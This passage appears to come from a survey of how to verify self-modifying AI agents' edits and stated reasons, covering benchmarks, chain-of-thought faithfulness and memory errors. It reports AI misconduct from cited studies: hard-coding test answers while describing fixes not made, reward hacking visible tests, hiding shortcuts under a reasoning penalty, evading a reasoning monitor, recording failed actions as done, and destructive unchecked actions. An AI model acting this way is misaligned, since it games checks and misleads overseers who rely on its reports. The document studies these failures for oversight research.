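A task can start passing even though the agent never used the new tool that was supposed to fix it. To guard against this, *HarnessX* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds an "attribution signature" field to the manifest. It describes a trace that should appear in the next action logs if the edit took effect, such as at least one call to the new tool. The editor, Claude Opus 4.6, also has to run any new code before submitting it and paste the output into the manifest. This adds a kind of claim that the original design lacked, which a reader can check by comparing the pasted output with the log of the editor's session.

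Their worked example comes from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was attempting 103 of these, and every Wikipedia page it fetched came back empty. The editor wrote a tool that gets article text directly from Wikipedia's servers. The editor predicted that seven tasks would improve and listed none as at risk. Five of the seven improved, the number of solved tasks rose from 77 to 82, and, according to the logs, the agent had called the tool.

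The tool fixed retrieval for most of the newly passing tasks, but an analysis of the logs one round later found that the agent had passed the others by exploiting regularities in the answer format that the checking program accepted. For those tasks, the prediction was right but the explanation was wrong. The signature did not reveal this because a single call to the tool anywhere in the benchmark satisfied it. A stricter signature could require a call in each named task and require the answer to appear in the text that the tool returned.

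The signature is still useful because it can refute a claim with little effort. If an agent credits a new tool with an improvement and the logs contain no calls to that tool, the claim is false. Finding calls in the logs is only weak evidence that the claim is true.

### Asking the agent what got in its way

*HARNESS COMPASS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tries to improve the evidence the editor starts from. After each failed task, the system shows the model its action log and asks where the harness got in its way and what tools would have helped. It first asks without revealing whether the attempt succeeded, so the model has less opportunity to invent an explanation for a known failure. Then it reveals the result and asks whether the harness, the agent's own reasoning, an ambiguous task or the environment was to blame.

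A second model call compares the answers with the log. A complaint about an existing tool counts only if the log shows the difficulty, and a request for a new tool counts only if the log shows a gap that the tool would fill. This check is necessary because an agent can blame the harness for its own mistakes. However, the model writes its report by rereading the log, so the report may add little to what any careful reader could find there.

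GPT-5.4 filled every role in the experiment. The system evolved the harness on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that people have checked, and kept another 450 as held-out tasks. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time:

| Harness | 50 tasks used for evolution | 450 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 54.0% | 51.6% |
| Ban on task-specific edits | 62.0% | 58.4% |
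| Agent's own reports added | 66.0% | 55.8% |
| Separate tracks for code and advice added | 66.0% | 60.4% |

The agent's reports raised the score on the tasks it had reported on by two tasks out of 50 and lowered the score on the others by about 12 out of 450. Neither difference is large, but the pattern suggests that the complaints were specific to particular tasks, even after the comparison with the logs. With the last part of the method added, the held-out score was higher than before the reports. The experiment has no version with separate tracks but no reports, so it doesn't show whether the reports contributed to the final result.

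### Edits that arrive together

When a round contains several edits, the results show their combined effect. Two of the edits for round 5 in *Agentic Harness Engineering* were meant to stop the agent from deleting its result after finishing a task. One added a rule to the prompt, and the other made the shell tool block such deletions. Both were predicted to fix the same four tasks, so any fix would count in favour of both.

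A reader can sometimes use the logs to separate the effects of different edits. In one of the four tasks, which required rendering an image, the agent still tried to delete the finished file after the edits, and the tool stopped it. The new rule in the prompt had evidently not been enough, but a program that scores predictions would have attributed the fix to that rule.

Separating the effects of edits requires testing each one on its own. Lin and colleagues did this at the end of the run by adding one part of the final harness at a time to the original. The new memory alone raised the score by 5.6 percentage points, the tools by 3.3 and the middleware (code that runs between the agent's steps) by 2.2. The new system prompt lowered it by 2.3. The three gains add up to 11.1 points, but the full harness gained only 7.3. Lin and colleagues attribute the shortfall to overlap, since several parts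 made the agent recheck its work and used up its time. An edit's effect therefore depends on what else is in the harness, so a prediction that was right when the editor made it can become wrong after later edits.

The Wikipedia edit has the same problem. Besides adding the tool, it restored the settings from two rounds earlier, because a change in the previous round had lowered the score from 80 solved tasks to 77. Restoring the settings could by itself account for about three of the five tasks gained. The editor had also proposed a version that only restored the settings, but the reviewing agent rejected it. Running both versions would have shown how much the tool added.

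Harm can build up across rounds as well. In a customer-service benchmark for a telephone company, five successive edits in HarnessX each added a reminder to the agent's instructions. Of the 45 improvements predicted in the manifests, 41 happened. The reviewing agent noticed that all five edits were of the same kind, but it approved a sixth because the predictions had been accurate and the system had recorded no regressions. The reminders had begun to conflict, and the success rate fell from 94.7% to 80.7%. The prediction record did not reveal the problem because it counted only the tasks that the editor expected to improve.

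In each round, HarnessCompass produces two new versions of the harness, one with changes only to code and the other with changes only to written guidance. It tests both, then starts from the better one and adds the edits from the other that seem compatible. This separates the effects of the two groups of edits but not those of individual edits within a group. The system accepts the merged version if the better of the two beat the old harness, so it adopts a combination it has not yet run.

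### Luck between runs

An agent's results vary from run to run, and two attempts per task leave a lot to chance. An agent that solves a task half the time will fail both attempts in a quarter of rounds. After such a round, it has a three-in-four chance of passing at least one of the next two attempts even if nobody changes anything, so an editor that predicted a fix would often appear to be right.

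*Agentic Harness Engineering* makes this more likely by instructing the editor to treat tasks with one pass and one failure as the most valuable to work on. This is a sensible way to raise the score, since the agent has already solved each of these tasks once, but their results are also the most likely to change without any edit to the harness. A fairer baseline would be the number of named tasks that pass when the unedited harness is run again.

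HarnessX counts a task as solved if either of two attempts succeeds, which can hide a decline. If the agent's chance of success on each attempt falls from 90% to 60%, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds falls only from 99% to 84%. The system rejects any edit that breaks a solved task, but it could easily accept an edit that made the agent less reliable on many tasks. Chen and colleagues say this is why their safeguard missed the damage from the reminders. They also estimate that the margin of error for a single round on GAIA is about 8.5 percentage points, larger than the 4.9-point gain from the Wikipedia edit.

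### Gains that exist only on the test

A manifest normally names tasks that the editor has already studied, so a correct prediction does not necessarily mean the edit will help on other tasks. The harness that gained 7.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2 gained 0.4 on SWE-bench Verified, or two tasks out of 500. It still gained between 2.3 and 10.1 points on Terminal-Bench 2 with other models or with different reasoning settings for GPT-5.4. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same method on their own 50 tasks, it gained 9 points on those tasks and 3.1 on the held-out ones.

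Held-out tasks don't catch every misleading gain, because they usually share a checking program with the tasks used for evolution. On C++ projects, Haiku's score on 50 held-out tasks rose from 12.9% to 87.1% with the TRIAGE harness. Much of that gain probably came from the rule against touching test files, which stopped correct fixes from conflicting with the benchmark's own tests. The final instructions also told the agent not to add test cases to verify its fix, though many maintainers would want them. Haiku did nothing dishonest, and the editor described the conflict accurately, but readers would be wrong to take the rise as a measure of better bug fixing.

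*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 study from the machine-learning conference ICLR, measures how often test scores fail to reflect real performance. Its agents repeatedly optimised GPU kernels (small programs for graphics processors) or solutions to algorithm problems, rather than editing their own harnesses. The agents could see their results on public tests, while the researchers kept other tests hidden. In 73.8% of the kernel optimisations and 46.8% of the algorithm optimisations, the public score improved but performance on the hidden tests did not.

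The study calls all of these cases reward hacking, although its definition also covers accidental overfitting to the visible tests. The share of these cases grew with run length, from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. If self-modification follows the same pattern, predictions checked against a fixed set of tasks will become less informative as a run goes on, even if they remain correct.

The researchers also had agents stop and criticise their own work, either at random or after a sudden jump in the public score. This lowered the rate by about 17 to 19 percentage points in some of the kernel experiments. It made no consistent difference on the algorithm problems, and in some settings the rate went up. Self-criticism is therefore a poor substitute for tests that the agent cannot see.

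## Whether the stated reason was the actual reason

An agent can describe its diff accurately, predict the result correctly and still give a false reason for the edit. The agent in the invented example said it chose a longer timeout over parallel tests because the change was smaller, but its log contained evidence that the real reason was a package that would not install. The diff is the same whichever reason is true, so reading it more closely can't show which one is.

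The two reasons imply different choices if the package had worked. The agent would usually have chosen parallel tests if the broken package was decisive, but would still have chosen the timeout if size was decisive. A counterfactual test creates the situation that never arose. The experimenter changes only the supposed influence, then checks whether the choice changes and whether the explanation mentions the influence.

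*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) applies this test to short statements, placed after an answer, of what the model relied on. It distinguishes two kinds of error:

| | Explanation cites the influence | Explanation does not cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Influence changed the answer | Accurate | Omission |
| Influence made no difference | False attribution | Accurate |

The overall score is

balanced accuracy = 1 − (omission rate + false-attribution rate) / 2

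A model that leaves out 60% of the real influences and cites 10% of the irrelevant ones scores 1 − (0.6 + 0.1)/2 = 0.65. A model that never cites anything makes no false attributions but omits every real influence, so it scores 0.5, the same as a model that cites everything.

### Hints that models use but don't mention

Researchers developed the test on exam questions, where an influence is easy to plant. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but in their reasoning they gave other reasons for the choice and didn't mention the pattern.

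In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Kaplan and colleagues (2023) inserted mistakes into a model's chain of thought or paraphrased it, instead of altering the question, and checked whether the final answer changed. Suppose a model's reasoning says that twelve crates of eight bottles make 96. If the model still answers 96 after someone changes that line to 86, the line did not produce the answer. The models' answers depended heavily on their reasoning in some tasks and very little in others. On most of the tasks, larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning.

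Chen and colleagues (2025) also used planted hints to test reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. They asked each question with and without a hint and kept the cases where the hint had changed the answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

These percentages depend partly on how acknowledgements are counted. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied different classifiers to the same 10,276 chains of thought, all from cases where a hint had influenced the answer. A search for set phrases found an acknowledgement of the hint in 74.4% of them. Adding a language model to the search raised the figure to 82.6%. The chains came from 12 open-weight models, so the gap between these figures and the 25% and 39% may reflect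 differences in models and hints as well as in counting method.

Whether a model acknowledges a hint depends even more on the kind of hint. Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The model acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but reported fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. Perhaps it discusses harmful hints because they conflict with its own working. If so, a self-modifying agent would be more likely to mention evidence it disputed than evidence it followed.

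Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A model's computation runs through many channels at once, so any account of it in sentences has to leave things out. When Zaman and Srivastava applied other measures of faithfulness to the chains of thought that failed the hint test, many passed, including more than half of those from some models. Hints also appeared far more often in the models' output when the models were allowed to generate more text.

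The objection is reasonable for a chain of thought, which isn't written for a reader. It is weaker for a changelog that says "I chose this because it is the smaller change", because a reader will take that as the main reason. If size didn't affect the choice, the statement is false, even if the changelog had to be short.

### When the model needs its reasoning

In 2025, replies from Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind and from Sydney Von Arx at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued that hint tests give an overly pessimistic picture. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), their point is that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. A model can copy an answer from a hint without writing anything down, but if it has to work through ten steps to use a piece of information, it generally has to write them out, and a reader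 can find them.

The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's model of that name can often get past a monitor that reads its reasoning when it has a motive to, but that it does worse on hard tasks as a result.

The argument supports some claims about an edit more strongly than others. An agent that traces a fault through five files probably needs to reason in writing, so its chain of thought is decent evidence of how it found the fault. Choosing between two obvious fixes takes much less reasoning, and the model may settle on one before it writes the comparison. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites work by Boppana and colleagues in which models kept generating reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. The stated reason for a choice is therefore probably less reliable than the analysis that came before it.

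Agents have a further problem because much of what influences them arrives through tools. Gema (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, built a test of 5,100 samples in which the model receives a cue about someone's preferences. The cue appears either in the user's message or in a tool's output, and is either a plain summary or a raw document from which the model has to infer the preference. Every model adopted the preference without saying so more often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user. In 28 of 30 comparisons, models also did this more often with raw documents than with summaries.

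An agent that edits its own harness gets nearly all its evidence through tools, mostly as raw logs, test output and files. Models were less open about cues from tools than about cues in user messages. Telling them to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap for seven models, but in some cases this was because they became less open about cues in user messages.

A model's reasoning can help a reader detect what the model is doing, a property researchers call monitorability, without faithfully describing what caused its behavior. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (November 2026) argues that evidence for either property does not establish the other. One of its experiments measured the correlation between whether a model mentioned an appeal to authority and how strongly changes to the model's internal state restored an answer.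 The correlation was almost zero (0.006) across 30 cases. It was 0.577 among the nine where the answer had changed, but with so few cases that could easily be chance. The experiment leaves open whether models mention the cues that affect them most.

### Answers hard-coded from the tests

The experiment closest to a code edit is in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* by Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), who trained two small Google models, Gemma 3 with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, to repair faulty programs. The models were not editing themselves. Each prompt contained a program and some visible tests, and the reward depended only on passing those tests.

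A model can earn that reward without repairing anything by writing a lookup table that pairs each input in the visible tests with its expected output. The models learned to do this often. Their pass rate approached 100% on visible tests but levelled off at about 32% on hidden tests.

In one published example, a program was supposed to check whether one grid of symbols contains another. It came with eight visible tests and a comment telling the model not to hard-code them. After ordinary training, the model repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that the program didn't handle cases such as an empty list. It proposed comparing the grids with a sliding window and adding error handling. But it then submitted code that compared the input with each of the eight test cases and returned the stored answer.

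The eight inputs in this code could only have come from the tests, so we can see what influenced it without a rerun. The model left that influence out of its reasoning and described repairs it didn't make. A person who read the explanation and ran the visible tests would have found nothing wrong.

Jia and colleagues measured in two ways how often models disclosed the shortcut in their reasoning. A program searched the reasoning behind each lookup-table solution for similar lookup code, and a language model judged whether the reasoning revealed the shortcut. By both measures, ordinarily trained models almost never disclosed it, and the larger model disclosed it no more often than the smaller one.

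The models' silence depended on how they were trained. In one variant, only the reasoning part of each response contributed directly to the weight update. Models trained this way still hard-coded answers, but they usually wrote out the lookup table in their reasoning first. On the hard-coded solutions, the language-model judge found nearly complete disclosure. This makes the shortcut easy for a monitor to find, but writing out the table does not explain why the model chose the shortcut.

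Concealment can also increase when the training tasks contain nothing to conceal. Jia and colleagues trained another model, Qwen2.5-7B, on ordinary mathematics problems without hints, then tested it with wrong hints added. As ordinary training went on, the model became less likely to mention the hints it followed. With the modified training, it followed hints about as often but mentioned them in its reasoning in about 90% of those cases.

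A self-modifying agent scored on a fixed benchmark whose contents it can see has an incentive to tailor its edits to that benchmark. It could add a special case for one task and write that the edit "handles edge cases". A reviewer would spot something as crude as a lookup table in the diff. It would be much harder to tell whether a tool was written to suit the benchmark's format, so the reviewer would depend more on the stated reason.

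### Explanations that miss what moved the decision

Most real influences leave no such trace in the output. Tafveez (2026) tested them in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* by changing one factor at a time. GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to decide whether to deploy a system in a field such as healthcare or fraud detection. A successful deployment earned 100 points and a failed one lost 150. Before deciding, a model could inspect safety evidence, sometimes losing up to 60 points for doing so, or skip the inspection. It then explained its choice in three to five sentences.

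These explanations resemble the stated reason in a changelog more than a chain of thought does, because the model writes them for a reader after making a choice. Tafveez took cases in which a model had skipped the inspection, changed one factor, and asked again:

| Change | Decisions that switched to inspection | New explanations that mentioned the factor |
|---|---|---|
| No fee for the evidence | 91–100% | 97–100% |
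| More severe potential harm | 79–100% | 84–100% |
| A named report to look for, instead of scattered records | 48–80% | 20–68% |
| Probability of a problem raised to 70% | 9–66% | 92–97% for Sonnet 4.6 |

The ranges run from the lowest to the highest model. Fees and severity changed decisions, and the models' explanations mentioned them. Presentation often changed decisions without appearing in the explanation. Probability shows the opposite error. Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it almost every time, but raising the probability changed only 30% of Sonnet's decisions. The figure was 9% for o3, and only Opus 4.8 responded strongly, at 66%.

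The wider experiment gave similar evidence. Between 92% and 100% of the explanations for inspecting used expected-value reasoning, which weighs each outcome by its probability. Yet raising the stated probability from 10% to 70% changed the overall inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points. Models that inspected at very different rates also gave nearly the same explanation. Opus inspected in 96.3% of runs and o3 in 48.3%, but both described themselves as weighing costs and benefits.

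Tafveez chose cases where a change was likely to matter, so the figures show that a factor can decide the outcome, but not how often it does. Some groups contained only about 25 cases. Changing the presentation also required rewording the information about probability and severity, so the rewording may account for some of the effect.

A model's failure to mention presentation is also easier to excuse than its failure to mention a fee. The model receives only one version of the prompt, so it has no information about whether a different wording would have changed its answer. A person answering an opinion poll is in the same position. Asking a model for more honest explanations won't fix this omission, because the effect of the wording shows up only when versions are compared.

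The same thing could happen in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where o1 writes the request that the coding agent carries out. If rephrasing the request would have changed the edit, the phrasing is part of the reason for the edit, but the coding agent would be unlikely to mention it.

### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Developers might hope that penalising signs of cheating in a model's reasoning would help. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the results of a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes these results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

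During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. On this rough estimate, the penalty quadrupled the shortcuts the model didn't mention, from about 11 to 46, and removed few of the ones it admitted to, which fell from about 89 to 80. Someone who counted only suspicious words would have seen a large improvement.

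Google compared this with a similar run in which it had hidden the reasoning, and the model mentioned shortcuts at roughly the same rate throughout. This is fairly good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model's silence about shortcuts, although it comes from one small run. Google says it avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning, and it urges other developers to preserve this transparency.

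Selection can put similar pressure on a harness even if nobody changes the model's weights. Suppose a reviewing agent rejects edits whose explanations admit to exploiting the benchmark. The surviving edits will include honest improvements, but also exploits with innocent-sounding explanations. If the agent can edit its instructions for writing changelogs, versions of those instructions that produce such explanations will also survive more often. No published experiment has shown this in a self-modifying agent. It would be safer for reviewers to reject exploits based on what the diff does, regardless of whether the agent's explanation admits to them.

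### Whether the measures of faithfulness work

Planting a hint for every possible influence is slow, so researchers have looked for measures that work on any chain of thought. Jia and colleagues divide the problem into three properties, where P is the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer:

- **Sufficiency:** the reasoning determines the answer. The uncertainty that remains about A once C is known, written H(A | C), is low.
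- **Completeness:** the reasoning contains everything in the prompt that affected the answer. Once C is known, P gives almost no further information about A, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- **Necessity:** the model uses the reasoning. Changing C changes A.

A chain of thought can be sufficient without being necessary. For example, a model may write a tidy justification after it has decided. Anyone could infer the answer from that justification, but the model would have given the same answer without it. The agent's claim about the smaller change could be this kind of justification.

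The properties are harder to measure than to define. Jia and colleagues tried their measures on two models that had changed their answers in response to hints. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, so a good measure should rate Qwen3-8B as more faithful. Most did, but one measure of necessity, which compares the model's answers with and without access to its reasoning, rated DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B as more faithful by a clear and statistically significant margin.

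That result assumes that acknowledging a hint is the right test of faithfulness, which Zaman and Srivastava dispute. In *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) tried to avoid this problem by using tasks whose outputs reveal which intermediate steps the model must have computed. A chain of thought that misreports those steps is demonstrably unfaithful, whatever it says about hints. Their benchmark, BonaFide, contains 3,066 labelled chains of thought from ten models on 13 tasks.

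Most existing measures did little better than guessing, and they did worse on longer chains. The best measure for whole chains scored 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, which means it would rate a faithful chain above an unfaithful one about 70% of the time. The best measure for individual steps scored 0.59. Neither worked well across settings, and both needed a lot of computation.

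This weakens both sides of the argument about hints. Zaman and Srivastava used other measures to show that many chains were faithful despite omitting a hint. If those measures are close to guesswork, passing them is little evidence that a chain was faithful, but they can't show that it was unfaithful either.

Defenders of the measures can reasonably answer that Gur-Arieh and colleagues can label a reasoning chain only when the task forces certain steps, and most decisions of interest do not. A measure might fail on tasks with forced steps and still detect something useful elsewhere, such as whether an answer depends on the reasoning at all. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that also evaluates these measures, separates those that alter the written reasoning from those that intervene on the model's parameters. The two kinds may disagree.

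Length is the most serious problem for self-modifying agents, whose logs can run to hundreds of steps. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that the reasoning's influence on the answer faded at about 70% to 85% of the chain's length. In one model, Gemma, corrupting the reasoning improved accuracy. Agents tend to justify their choices near the end, so a reviewer who reads only the last few paragraphs may be reading the part that least affected the answer.

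A counterfactual test of one particular reason avoids much of this dispute because it requires only a record of what the agent chose and what it said, not a general score for a chain of thought.

### How to test the reason for a self-modification

For the invented edit to the test tool, the procedure would be:

1. Save the exact state just before the choice, including the harness, the model's settings and everything in its input.
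2. List the stated reason and its rivals. Here these are the size of the change and the broken package.
3. Restart the agent from that point many times without changing anything, to see how often it makes the same choice and gives the same reason.
4. Change one factor and repeat. One set of runs has a working package. In another, a ready-made helper makes parallel tests a one-line change, smaller than the edit to the timeout.
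5. Run a control with an irrelevant change of similar size, such as installing an unrelated package, since any alteration to the input may shift the results a little.
6. Classify each choice from the diff. Have someone who doesn't know which set a run came from record the reasons in the explanation.
7. Compare the sets, and look for omissions and false attributions.

Suppose each set has 40 runs. With nothing changed, the agent chooses the longer timeout 36 times. It gives the small size of the edit as its reason in 33 of those runs and the package in two. When the package works, it chooses the timeout 12 times. When parallel tests are the smaller change, it chooses the timeout 35 times.

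Fixing the package lowered the rate by 60 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 43 to 77. Reversing the sizes lowered it by 2.5 points, with an interval from −11 to 16. The agent usually cited size, which made little or no difference, and omitted the influence of the package. Forty runs are too few to rule out a modest effect of size, so the stated reason was probably a minor one at most.

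The test can mislead if two reasons are each enough on their own. An agent might avoid parallel tests because the package is broken and also because it prefers small edits. Removing only one reason would then change nothing, so both would look irrelevant. The experimenter also needs runs that remove both reasons, where the package works and parallel tests are the smaller change. If the agent switches to parallel tests only in those runs, both reasons influence its choice.

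Repeated runs from the same starting point also show what usually drives the choice, but not what happened in the run that produced the edit. This seldom matters to a reviewer, because the usual cause predicts the agent's next edit better than the cause in that one run.

In a system with several models, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, each model's choice needs its own test. Testing o1 would take little compute, since it makes its choice while writing one proposal. An experimenter could replace the log of the failed task with the log of another failure and see whether o1 still proposes the same improvement. If it does, and still presents the improvement as a response to the log, the log was not the reason. In the real run, o1 proposed line editing after three different failures, which suggests this result. The reason for keeping an edit is easier to establish, because the experimenter can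 read the selection program's rule.

No published study appears to have run the full test on an agent's reasons for modifying itself. The experiment by He described earlier came closest. It showed an editor a different failure and measured whether its revision still repaired the target, but did not compare the result with the reasons the editor gave. Pu, Gao and colleagues write in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that reviewers must be able to identify what changed in a self-modifying system and why the change was accepted. But they found that studies of systems that revise their own method of improvement focus on capability gains.

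*why do models task game* used the same approach to study why models cheat, varying what DeepSeek v4 Pro believed about its situation. Whether the model gamed a task depended on its beliefs about oversight, how capable it thought the grader was, and whether it expected points for partial success. The same method would suit the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent 114, which removed the detector's markers. If its parent made that edit mainly when it believed someone was checking for made-up tool calls, a preference for structured records would not explain it.

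## How errors in the record carry over to later iterations

A false claim in an agent's changelog misleads the people who review its work. When the agent modifies itself over many rounds, the next editor may also read the claim and base its edit on it.

Systems differ in how much of the record the editor sees. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 reads the parent's code, including any comments from earlier edits, but gets no separate changelog. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, the editor reads the verdicts on its earlier edits. Other agents save notes to a memory, which the harness later adds to the model's input. An agent that saves a false note has modified itself for the worse, even if its code is sound.

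### What happens to one false entry

Suppose the agent in the invented example saves a note about its test tool: "Timeouts fixed and tested." But it ran its tests before it added the line that cuts off most of the output, so nobody has tested the version the note describes.

Agents often save information to memory as more settled than it is. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined the long-term memory of two personal assistants, Hermes and OpenJarvis, for proposals that the user had never acknowledged. The assistants had recorded 86–100% of the proposals they stored as confirmed information or as facts about the user. Similarly, an agent that only planned to rerun its tests could record that it had done so.

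In a web-browsing task described in *AMBER* (2026), an agent called MemAgent tried to empty a field on a page with a command that the browser tool rejected. MemAgent noted the failure in its reasoning but recorded the command as done in its memory, and it issued the same command seven times in total. The paper's own agent, which can add to its memory but not overwrite it, recorded the rejection and switched to a command that worked.

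Once an error is in memory, contrary evidence may not remove it. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent whose memory placed it in the bathroom with a metal pot containing an unknown substance, when it was actually in the kitchen and the pot was empty. The next update corrected the room but kept the claim about the pot, which remained through several more updates even though the agent repeatedly saw that the pot was empty. The wrong room later reappeared in memory. The note about the test tool would be harder to correct, because the agent sees the shortened output but no sign that anything is missing.

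The agent may also apply a note to a situation it doesn't fit. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asked an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to delete a scheduled job and told it not to bother confirming. The agent saved a much broader rule: "Do not ask for confirmation on destructive/irreversible actions." It later handled two appointments that looked like duplicates. Without the note, it compared the records and found that they belonged to different people. With the note, it cancelled one without checking the records, and the person lost her last chance to enrol before a deadline. The agent acted unsafely in all ten runs with the note and in none of the ten without it.

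The note about the test tool could stop a search in the same way. Suppose the agent starts failing tasks in repositories with long test output, because the tool discards the lines that name the failing test. The next editor reads that the tool is fixed and tested, rules it out, and concludes that the agent reads the tool's output carelessly. It adds an instruction to read more carefully, which cannot bring back the missing lines. The bad edit stays, and the record now also contains a wrong diagnosis. Reverting edits whose predictions fail wouldn't necessarily remove the bad edit, because the longer timeout may well have fixed the tasks that the agent named in its prediction.

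*StateWise* (2026) tested how much harm one entry can do by comparing 150 cases in which a single memory record was correct, corrupted or absent. Corrupting the record, with the rest of memory unchanged, substantially reduced task completion and led to unsafe actions. Removing it made the agents safer but did little to improve task completion, because they needed the information it should have contained. Likewise, deleting the whole note about the test tool would lose the true and useful fact that the agent has already changed the timeout.

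By the time someone finds the error, later entries may depend on it. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a repair method that follows recorded links from a faulty memory to the claims, plans and other memories that drew on it. The method keeps any that are also supported by an unaffected source, such as a tool's output. In the example, it would keep the claim that the timeout is 300 seconds, because the diff confirms that value, but the diagnosis of careless reading would lose its support. The method needs recorded links, which an ordinary prose changelog doesn't contain.

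### The odds of a clean record

Even a low error rate makes a long record unlikely to be entirely true. Suppose that each entry has a 5% chance of being false, and that the entries are independent, meaning that one false entry makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that a record of 40 entries contains at least one false one is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

or 87%, with an average of two false entries per record. At an error rate of 1%, the chance would be 33%. The 5% is only an illustration.

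Real errors are not independent. The unfaithful claims that Yang and colleagues found were clustered in a minority of reports, perhaps because some tasks are harder to check or because one misunderstanding produces several false statements. At a given error rate, clustering means that fewer records contain errors, but those that do contain more of them. If false entries always came in blocks of five, the same 5% rate would give a 40-entry record a 34% chance of containing an error, and each affected record would have at least five false entries.

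An agent's later entries can also inherit errors from earlier ones. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) gave agents calculations in which each step used earlier answers, some of which had dropped out of the agent's input. In one example, step 7 needed two earlier answers but only one remained. Some agents noticed the loss and carried on with an invalid substitute. They then did the arithmetic in later steps correctly but with a wrong number, which the paper calls a cascade error. Checking one of those later steps by itself would not reveal the problem.

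Suppose an entry is false 5% of the time when the previous entry is true, but 50% of the time when the previous entry is false. Over 40 entries, the average number of false entries is about 3.6, compared with 2 if the error rate were always 5%. The chance of at least one false entry is 87% in both cases, because the higher rate applies only after the first error.

Repetition can make an inherited error look well supported. If five notes repeat the claim that the test tool passed, they may seem like five pieces of evidence even though they all come from one source. To address this problem, Memory Echo, cited by Pu and colleagues, proposes admitting only one record from each group with a common source.

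Entries can also become false after the agent writes them. Each self-modification may change something an earlier entry described, so the oldest entries in a long run are the most likely to be out of date.

### When the file and the code disagree

Instruction files make it easier to study how coding agents treat outdated text. These files, such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, describe how a project works, and agents read them at the start of each session. They sometimes go out of date. For 13 days after the database company Supabase moved its dashboard to a new version of React, a library for building web pages, an instruction file in its repository still described the dashboard as using the old version.

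Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and all the existing code followed another. For example, the file might tell agents to report progress with Python's print command, while every module used a logging system. Adding a feature to each project required four or five such choices. Across the projects, each convention appeared sometimes in the file and sometimes in the code, so a model's own preferences favoured neither side. Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running on GPT-6 Sol, attempted every project twice with no special guidance.

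The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. The rest matched neither.

The two agents then attempted every project twice more. For these attempts, the user's own instruction file included one extra sentence, an instruction to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when the documentation disagreed and to point out each inconsistency in the final reply.

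| | Claude Code: no sentence | Claude Code: sentence added | Codex: no sentence | Codex: sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Replies that named a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

Claude Code almost always noticed the conflict, but it described the existing code as breaking the rules and wrote new code to match the file. In 20 of its 80 runs without the sentence, Codex rewrote working code to fit the outdated file, deleting a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs. In one project, Codex replaced a list of named options with plain text values because the file specified them, and the tests could no longer find the list. With the sentence, all 160 runs passed their tests.

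Xu and Wu attribute this behaviour to how the text reaches the model. The agent software presents the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that text hidden in a web page cannot take control of an agent. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit another. An agent could follow the file because it reasonably assumes that the project's owner wants new code written that way, and the added sentence would correct that assumption too.

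The experiment tests outdated text in general, not changelogs that an agent wrote about itself. The files contained commands, whereas a changelog mostly describes past events. An agent may also trust its own notes more or less than a project's instructions. How the record reaches the model may matter too. A memory that the harness inserts into the prompt resembles an instruction file, but a changelog that the agent opens with a tool arrives as tool output, like the code.

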